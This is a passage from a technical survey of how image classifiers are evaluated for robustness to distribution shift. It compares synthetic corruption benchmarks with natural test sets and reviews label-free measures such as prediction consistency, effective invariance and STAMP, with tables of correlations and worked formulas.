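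If some synthetic changes predict natural robustness better than others, a well-chosen set might predict it better than ImageNet-C does. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) tested this with 40 candidate corruptions, including rotations, colour changes, blurs and noise. It used the overlap score described earlier, which measures how much training on each of two corruptions helps with the other.

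Laugros and colleagues listed each corruption's overlaps with all the others, then used a clustering algorithm to group corruptions with similar lists. Five of the six resulting categories have a clear theme: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture. As a check, they measured the accuracy drops of 21 ImageNet models under every corruption. The average correlation between two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories.

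They then assembled 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs. For each benchmark, they correlated the models' average drops in accuracy with their drops on the five natural test sets.

| Design | Corruptions in total | Average correlation with natural drops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 each | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 categories, 1 each | 6 | 0.716 |
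| 4 categories, 3 each | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 categories, 2 each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 each | 18 | 0.748 |

The number of corruption categories, the balance among them and the size of the benchmark all affected the correlation. Spreading six corruptions over six categories instead of two raised the correlation by 0.048 without enlarging the benchmark. Tripling the benchmark's size after that added only 0.032.

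The correlation fell to 0.680 in the most unbalanced benchmarks of 12 corruptions, where seven corruptions came from one category and one from each of the others. This is lower than the 0.716 for benchmarks with one corruption per category, so adding six corruptions from a single category made the average a worse predictor.

Laugros and colleagues selected a benchmark of 18 corruptions with little overlap from the largest balanced designs and called it ImageNet-Syn2Nat. The table compares its correlations with the higher of those for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P is an older benchmark that measures how often predictions flip along sequences of slightly altered images.

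| Natural test set | ImageNet-Syn2Nat | Better of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

ImageNet-Syn2Nat averages 0.748, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the two older benchmarks. Random benchmarks of the same design also average 0.748, so the higher average comes from the design rather than the final selection.

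These correlations are far higher than those of Taori and colleagues. I expect the main reason is that the ones here use raw accuracy drops instead of effective robustness.

Laugros and colleagues write that their models have comparable clean accuracies, but the models range from a ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101 and include an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, a similar adversarially trained network has 62% clean accuracy, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Differences that large can affect the drops on every test at once. This may also be why the older benchmarks do so well on ImageNetV2, the test set that clean accuracy predicts best.

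The sample is also small. Even if the 21 models were independent, a correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.89, and many of them are variants of the same network. The effects of balance and variety are plausible and consistent across the five test sets, but the exact ranking of benchmarks could change with other models.

### Consequences for a battery

An evaluator adding one more transformation should take it from a family the battery lacks. For a typical home-made battery, a noise transformation would probably add more than another hue shift. Averaging within each family and then across families prevents a large family from dominating the score.

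The evaluator should also plot transformed accuracy against clean accuracy for at least a dozen ordinary models. If a new model lies on the trend, its high average shows only that it is a good classifier. If it lies well above the trend, the evaluator should then run it on at least one natural test set, preferably one that resembles the expected use.

A battery of transformations is most useful where clean accuracy poorly predicts accuracy on shifted images. Miller and colleagues found such a case in slides of breast tissue from a hospital not represented in the training data. Networks with 95% clean accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new slides. Differences in staining and imaging cause much of this shift. Synthetic changes can imitate these differences, as in the prostate-tissue tests described earlier.

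### Newer evidence

Two recent studies show how much the answer depends on the natural shift and on the measure. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Yoo and Yoon (2025) compared five augmentation methods with ordinary training. They tested on corrupted images and on PACS and OfficeHome, two collections that show the same classes in several styles, such as photographs and drawings. For these collections, they trained the networks on some styles and tested them on another.

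| Training method | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | PACS accuracy | OfficeHome accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 79.8 | 68.2 |
| AugMix | 69.3 | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| RandAugment | 66.9 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| PixMix | 61.5 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| DeepAugment | 56.7 | 64.4 | 44.7 |
| StyleAug | 75.5 | 83.7 | 64.5 |

DeepAugment is the best method on ImageNet-C and by far the worst on both style collections, while StyleAug is the worst on ImageNet-C and the best on PACS. The rank correlation between performance on ImageNet-C and on PACS is −0.77. With only six methods, this is weak evidence of a negative relation, but it gives no support for using one test to predict the other.

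Some of the figures should be read with caution. AugMix barely beats ordinary training on ImageNet-C, although Mintun and colleagues measured a gain of almost nine points. PixMix has the same error, 61.51, on ImageNet-C and on the TinyImageNet version, which may be a copying mistake. The style tests use networks trained on different data, so the table compares training methods rather than individual models.

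Yoo and Yoon argue that augmentations help when they produce many images close to the original, because training on such images leads to flat minima. Their bound on the error under a shift has three parts: the error on the augmented training data, a term for the complexity of the model, and half the divergence between the training and test distributions. Flatness reduces only the complexity term. If the two distributions never produce the same images, as with photographs and sketches, half the divergence equals 1, and the bound permits an error of 100%. The theory therefore can't predict which methods will stay accurate under a large change of style.

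*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) compared small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. One group started from random weights, and a second was fine-tuned from a pretrained teacher network. A third started from random weights but learned to copy the teacher's attention, which determines how the network combines image patches. Ponnock calls the retained share of clean accuracy "effective robustness". The natural figures are averages over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2, and the last column is calculated from the others. All figures are percentages, and each comes from a single training run.

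| Training | Clean accuracy | Share retained, natural shifts | Share retained, ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 89.2 | 49.4 | 75.5 | 67 |
| Copied attention, full training | 88.5 | 49.0 | 70.7 | 63 |
| Copied attention, stopped early | 82.5 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 53 |
| From scratch | 85.0 | 42.0 | 72.2 | 61 |

The network trained from scratch retains the smallest share of its accuracy under natural shifts, but on ImageNet-C it retains a larger share than either network with copied attention. For the fully trained networks, this reversal appears only in the share retained. Their raw accuracies on ImageNet-C rank in the same order as under natural shifts, because clean accuracy affects both in the same direction. For the network that stopped early, the order also reverses in raw accuracy.

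Ponnock reports the mismatch without explaining it, and notes that the ImageNet-C results for fine-tuning and for training from scratch each come from a single run. Three fully trained runs with copied attention retained between 70.7% and 71.2%, so chance variation among them is small compared with their gap to fine-tuning. The network trained from scratch leads them by only 1.0 to 1.5 points, which could more easily be due to chance.

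### Shifts that pixel edits cannot imitate

Some natural shifts change what a picture shows, and editing the existing pixels can't reproduce that change. For example, a perspective warp tilts a photograph like a sheet of paper, so it can't show the back of a chair or a part of the chair that was outside the frame.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on a network that labels items of clothing. They selected photographs that differed in the size of the items, how much of them was hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. The network's mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the right labels above the wrong ones, fell from 77.6 to an average of 55.1. Five augmentation methods raised the average on shifted photographs to between 55.8 and 57.3, no more than expected from their gains on unshifted photographs.

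Backgrounds cause a similar problem. Each automatic wildlife camera watches one scene, so a classifier can learn to associate a particular clearing with deer. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers on cameras that were absent from training, which differ in angle, lighting and background. Among networks trained from scratch, clean accuracy explained only 54% of the variation in accuracy on the new cameras. A battery of transformations can darken images from the old cameras, but it can't give them a new background.

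New styles change more than colour, since a cartoonist also alters an animal's proportions and leaves out most of its detail. Generated images, like those of Dünkel and colleagues, can reproduce some of these changes, but a fixed edit such as solarisation can't.

A subpopulation shift keeps the same classes but changes which subclasses they contain. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses the BREEDS benchmark, which puts different subclasses of the same broad class into the training and test sets. For example, a network might learn "dog" from terriers and hounds and then have to recognise poodles. Testing the network on blurred images of terriers doesn't measure whether it can recognise poodles.

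Label frequencies can change even when the pictures of each class stay the same. Editing pixels doesn't reproduce this shift, because it leaves the number of images per class unchanged, but an evaluator can calculate the shift's effect on overall accuracy from the accuracy for each class. Suppose a screening model is right on 90% of diseased scans and 70% of healthy ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 80%. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, its accuracy would be $0.05\times90\%+0.95\times70\%=71\%$. The same reweighting works for accuracy under each transformation, provided that the scans within each class look the same in the clinic as in the test set.

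## Measuring stability without labels

Average transformed accuracy requires the correct class of every test image, but images from actual use usually come without labels. For example, a hospital with a new scanner soon has thousands of scans that an expert would have to read one by one to label. An evaluator can still transform the unlabelled scans and check whether the classifier's outputs stay the same.

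Prediction consistency measures how often they do. With $n$ images and $K$ transformations, it is

$$s=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_k(x_i))=f(x_i)\big].$$

Here the model's own output $f(x_i)$ replaces the label $y_i$.

A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture illustrates the flaw. Its consistency is 100% because its answer never changes, but its accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes is 10%, with or without transformations.

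Real classifiers can behave much like this on rare classes. In the retinal-scan task that Kalita and Singh studied, only 8% of the training scans showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), while the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. A ResNet-18 recognised 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Its overall accuracy was 63% and its consistency was 91%. One of the six transformations, a rotation by 2 degrees, left these 28-by-28-pixel images unchanged, which raised the consistency by about two points.

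### Penalising changed outputs

An early design came from a competition called "Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning". Entrants had to turn a trained network and its dataset into one number that indicates how well the network handles new images. Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, altered a sample of the training images by flipping, cropping, brightening and similar changes. Each pair of image $i$ and change $k$ receives a penalty:

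$$q_{ik}=\begin{cases}d_{ik} & \text{if the predicted class stays the same}\\ \lambda_k & \text{if it changes}\end{cases}$$

Here $d_{ik}$ is the difference between the probabilities that the network gives the class before and after the transformation. The score is minus the sum of the penalties. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.90 after a flip, the penalty is 0.05. If the output changes to "dog", the penalty is 6.

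Aithal and colleagues reasoned that a good network should at least cope with weak changes, so failures under these should be penalized most. They counted a flip as weak because it preserves textures, and gave it a penalty of 6, compared with 2 or 3 for reducing the image to an edge map. But they chose the penalties by experiment, and the largest, up to 12, was for a flip combined with a saturation change, which hardly follows from their reasoning.

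The competition scored entries by how much information they gave about generalisation beyond what the training settings gave. The method came second, and its best submission scored 41.8 on the public set of networks and 10.6 on the private one. The score may have fallen because the penalties fitted the public networks too closely or because the private set was harder. Entries had to predict the gap between training and validation performance, so second place is not evidence about distribution shift. Using training images also avoids much of the "cat" problem, because most networks classify nearly all of them correctly.

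### Combining agreement with confidence

Consistency treats two hesitant guesses of "dog" the same as two confident ones. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a measure called effective invariance that takes confidence into account. Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class on the original image and $p'$ the probability of the predicted class on the transformed one. Then

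$$\text{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{p\,p'} & \text{if the two classes match}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the model's score is the mean over all images. Matching predictions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 score 0.79, while matching predictions at 0.3 score only 0.3.

They used rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which don't require blending pixels, and separately converted the images to greyscale. Across 150 ImageNet models, the correlation between effective invariance under rotation and accuracy was above 0.9 on most test sets, including shifted ones. For greyscale it was above 0.84. On the two hardest sets, where more than half the models scored below 20%, the rank correlations for the two transformations ranged from 0.70 to 0.86. Plain consistency also tracked accuracy, but less closely on shifted images.

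For each of six networks, effective invariance also correlated with accuracy across the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C, with correlations above 0.9. A falling score on new images could therefore warn of lower accuracy. However, severe corruption lowers both effective invariance and accuracy, so this is an easier test than most natural shifts.

Clean accuracy also predicts accuracy on many shifted sets, and these correlations don't show that invariance adds predictive information beyond it. A classifier that is always certain of "cat" still gets a perfect effective invariance score of 1. The correlation is high because none of the 150 models does this. Deng and colleagues also warn that networks designed to ignore rotation may not follow the trend.

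### Estimating accuracy from transformed sets

The measures above can rank models, but they don't give an accuracy figure. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, estimated one in four steps:

1. Take a labelled set from the same source as the training data.
2. Make a thousand or more altered versions of the whole set. Each version gets new backgrounds, cut from an unrelated photograph, and three of six transformations: autocontrast, rotation, translation, and changes of colour, brightness and sharpness.
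3. Use the old labels to compute the classifier's accuracy on every version.
4. Train a second model to predict this accuracy from statistics of the classifier's internal features, which require no labels.

The second model can then estimate accuracy on an unlabelled set. Step 3 calculates accuracies the same way as a transformation battery, but uses them as training data instead of as a final score.

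The second model has two versions. One estimates accuracy with a straight-line fit to the Fréchet distance between the features of the altered set and those of the training set. The other is a small neural network that also takes the features' averages and a summary of how they vary together. The table compares their estimates with the true accuracy, in percent, for a digit classifier (first two columns) and a classifier of 12 kinds of object. The estimates in the last row come from counting the predictions with a confidence above 0.7.

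| | SVHN | USPS | Pascal | Caltech | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.5 | 64.1 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 88.8 |
| Straight line | 26.3 | 50.1 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Neural network | 27.5 | 64.1 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 91.8 |
| Confidence above 0.7 | 10.1 | 43.6 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 90.2 |

The neural network's root-mean-square error was 1.5 points on digits and 3.0 on objects. The straight-line fit underestimated accuracy on Caltech by 13.6 points. The plain backgrounds in Caltech's photographs make them unlike the training images but easy to classify, so a large shift doesn't always mean low accuracy.

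Counting confident predictions was more accurate than the neural network on objects, with a typical error of 1.5 points. But the error rose to 7.0 points with a threshold of 0.9, and choosing the best threshold requires labels. The test also used only five real datasets, and the object classifier had already been trained on ImageNet.

The method assumes that the real shift resembles the transformations in step 2. Deng and Zheng point out that if the new images belonged to entirely different classes, the second model would still produce an estimate, but it would be wrong.

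### Checking the spread of predictions

A simple check for the "cat" problem is whether the predictions cover all the classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 label-free measures and found that those combining confidence with this spread generally worked best. Their preferred measure starts from a table $P$ with a row of class probabilities for each of $n$ images and a column for each of $k$ classes:

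$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert P\rVert_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values, and it is large when the rows hold confident predictions that differ from one another. With ten classes, a classifier that is always certain scores 1 if it divides its answers evenly among the classes and $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ if it always answers "cat".

Across models on a shifted test set, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy, compared with 0.66 for average confidence. It became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, since a good classifier's predictions should then be spread unevenly across classes. It requires no transformations, so an evaluator can easily report it beside consistency. But a classifier that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat would get the same score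 as a correct one.

### Consistency compared with the model's own confidence

Measuring consistency takes an extra run of the model for every transformation, while confidence comes with the original prediction. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh reported 201 evaluations of whether the extra runs help tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Their combined score gives equal weight to consistency under the six mild transformations and to how little the confidence changes. The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one.

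| Models | Confidence | Combined score | Consistency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

Confidence did better than the combined score in every group, and the combined score took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Making the six changes stronger made the combined score worse.

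The paper also explains why. A classifier first gives each class a raw score, and the margin $\gamma$ is the gap between the top two. A transformation can change the predicted class only if it closes this gap, which requires

$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert,$$

where $\Delta$ is the list of changes in the raw scores and $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is its length as a vector. With a margin of 4, for example, the length must be at least 2.83. The original output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only if transformations move the scores differently for wrong answers than for right ones. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.515, which is almost chance.

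The noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C were an exception. On these images, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 points, and the combined score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most useful transformation, probably because it removes some of the noise that caused the network's errors. Adding the consistency measures to confidence raised the AUROC by 0.13 when the researchers fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same corruption. The gain was only 0.002 when they fitted it on other families of corruption, so the benefit depended on having labels for the shift in question.

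Consistency was no more useful for comparing whole models. Across 13 models, clean accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.99 with accuracy under corruption, and the combined score added almost nothing. Consistency seemed to predict effective robustness, with a correlation of 0.79, but the correlation fell to 0.19 without one badly trained model. This evidence is limited because it comes from 13 models on one dataset of small images, and because clean accuracy left very little variation for any other measure to explain.

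### Comparing real pairs instead of transformed copies

A more hopeful result came a month earlier from Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*. They wanted to predict how models would rank at other hospitals using only images from the original source. Instead of transforming an X-ray, they compared it with another X-ray of the same patient. Their score is

$$\text{STAMP}=1-\frac{SV}{AV+10^{-8}},$$

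where $SV$ is the average squared distance between the model's outputs on two X-rays of one patient, and $AV$ is the same for two different patients. A high score means that outputs vary much more between patients than within them.

Dividing by $AV$ is meant to stop a model from scoring well just because its outputs barely vary. This fails when a model's output never changes, because both distances are then zero and the small constant that prevents division by zero makes the score a perfect 1. Mahbub and Biswas list constant outputs as a failure case.

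The study tested 44 chest X-ray models on four outside datasets. The table gives rank correlations with AUROC on those datasets. The last two rows cover only 31 and 40 of the models, respectively.

| Score computed on the original source | VinDr | CheXpert | MIMIC | RSNA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with disease labels | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.291 | 0.727 |
| STAMP | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.844 | 0.311 | 0.715 |
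| STAMP with rotated copies as pairs | 0.860 | 0.758 | 0.790 | 0.430 | 0.709 |
| A score from several test-time augmentations | 0.297 | 0.344 | 0.294 | 0.442 | 0.344 |

STAMP did almost as well as the labelled score without using any disease labels. It also captured information that the labelled score missed, since its correlation on VinDr was still 0.545 after controlling for that score. An evaluator without repeat scans could try rotated copies, which worked nearly as well as real pairs.

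Stability alone did not predict performance. Across 40 models, AUROC on VinDr had a correlation of −0.19 with low variation within patients, 0.64 with variation between patients, and 0.89 with the full ratio. This fits Kalita and Singh's finding that consistency alone is a weak signal.

On natural images, the rank correlations between STAMP and accuracy ranged from 0.905 to 0.984 across 27 models and five shifted test sets. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, they were still 0.66 to 0.95. This version still requires class labels for the source images, because it pairs different images of the same class, but it requires none for the shifted images.

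Mahbub and Biswas report several cases where the score failed. It averages over 14 findings, but RSNA tests only for pneumonia, and restricting the score to pneumonia raised the correlation from 0.311 to 0.663. On VinDr, the score ranked one ResNet-50 variant 21 places away from its true position because the model's outputs were unusually stable on the source hospital's repeat scans but not elsewhere.

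A model's outputs should differ more between two scans of the same patient when the recorded diagnosis has changed than when it has not. For many models they differed less, which raises doubts about what the score measures. Errors in the recorded diagnoses may partly explain this, but the outputs may also reflect the patient's build or other features unrelated to disease. The score also penalizes a model that correctly detects an illness that developed between two visits.

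### When the labelled and label-free measures agree

A transformation can make a right answer wrong, or a wrong answer right, only if it changes the answer. Clean accuracy $a$, average transformed accuracy $t$ and consistency $s$ on the same images therefore satisfy

$$|a-t|\le 1-s.$$

If a model has 90% clean accuracy and 96% consistency, its average transformed accuracy must be between 86% and 94%. The two measures should rank models similarly when the models have about the same clean accuracy and their consistencies differ clearly. At 70% consistency, the range is 30 points either way, and consistency is a poor guide to transformed accuracy. Both measures also penalise a model for correctly reading an upside-down 6 as a 9.

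Consistency cannot replace transformed accuracy when clean accuracy differs between models or is unknown, as it is on unlabelled images from a new setting. Suppose a model's accuracy on untransformed images falls from 90% to 60% at a new clinic with a different scanner, but its consistency is still 96%. Its transformed accuracy is now between 56% and 64%. Consistency does not reflect this drop because the new scanner causes the errors before the evaluator transforms the images.

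Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't solve this. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for classifiers that return sets of classes. If the shift can take any form, the same images are compatible with different labels, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which are right. Guarantees require an assumption about the shift, such as that the relationship between images and labels hasn't changed.

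Labelling a small sample is often the better remedy. With 200 randomly chosen scans from the new clinic, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is at most about 3.5 points, which is small enough to tell 60% from 90%. Consistency can then help monitor the many more scans that nobody has time to label.
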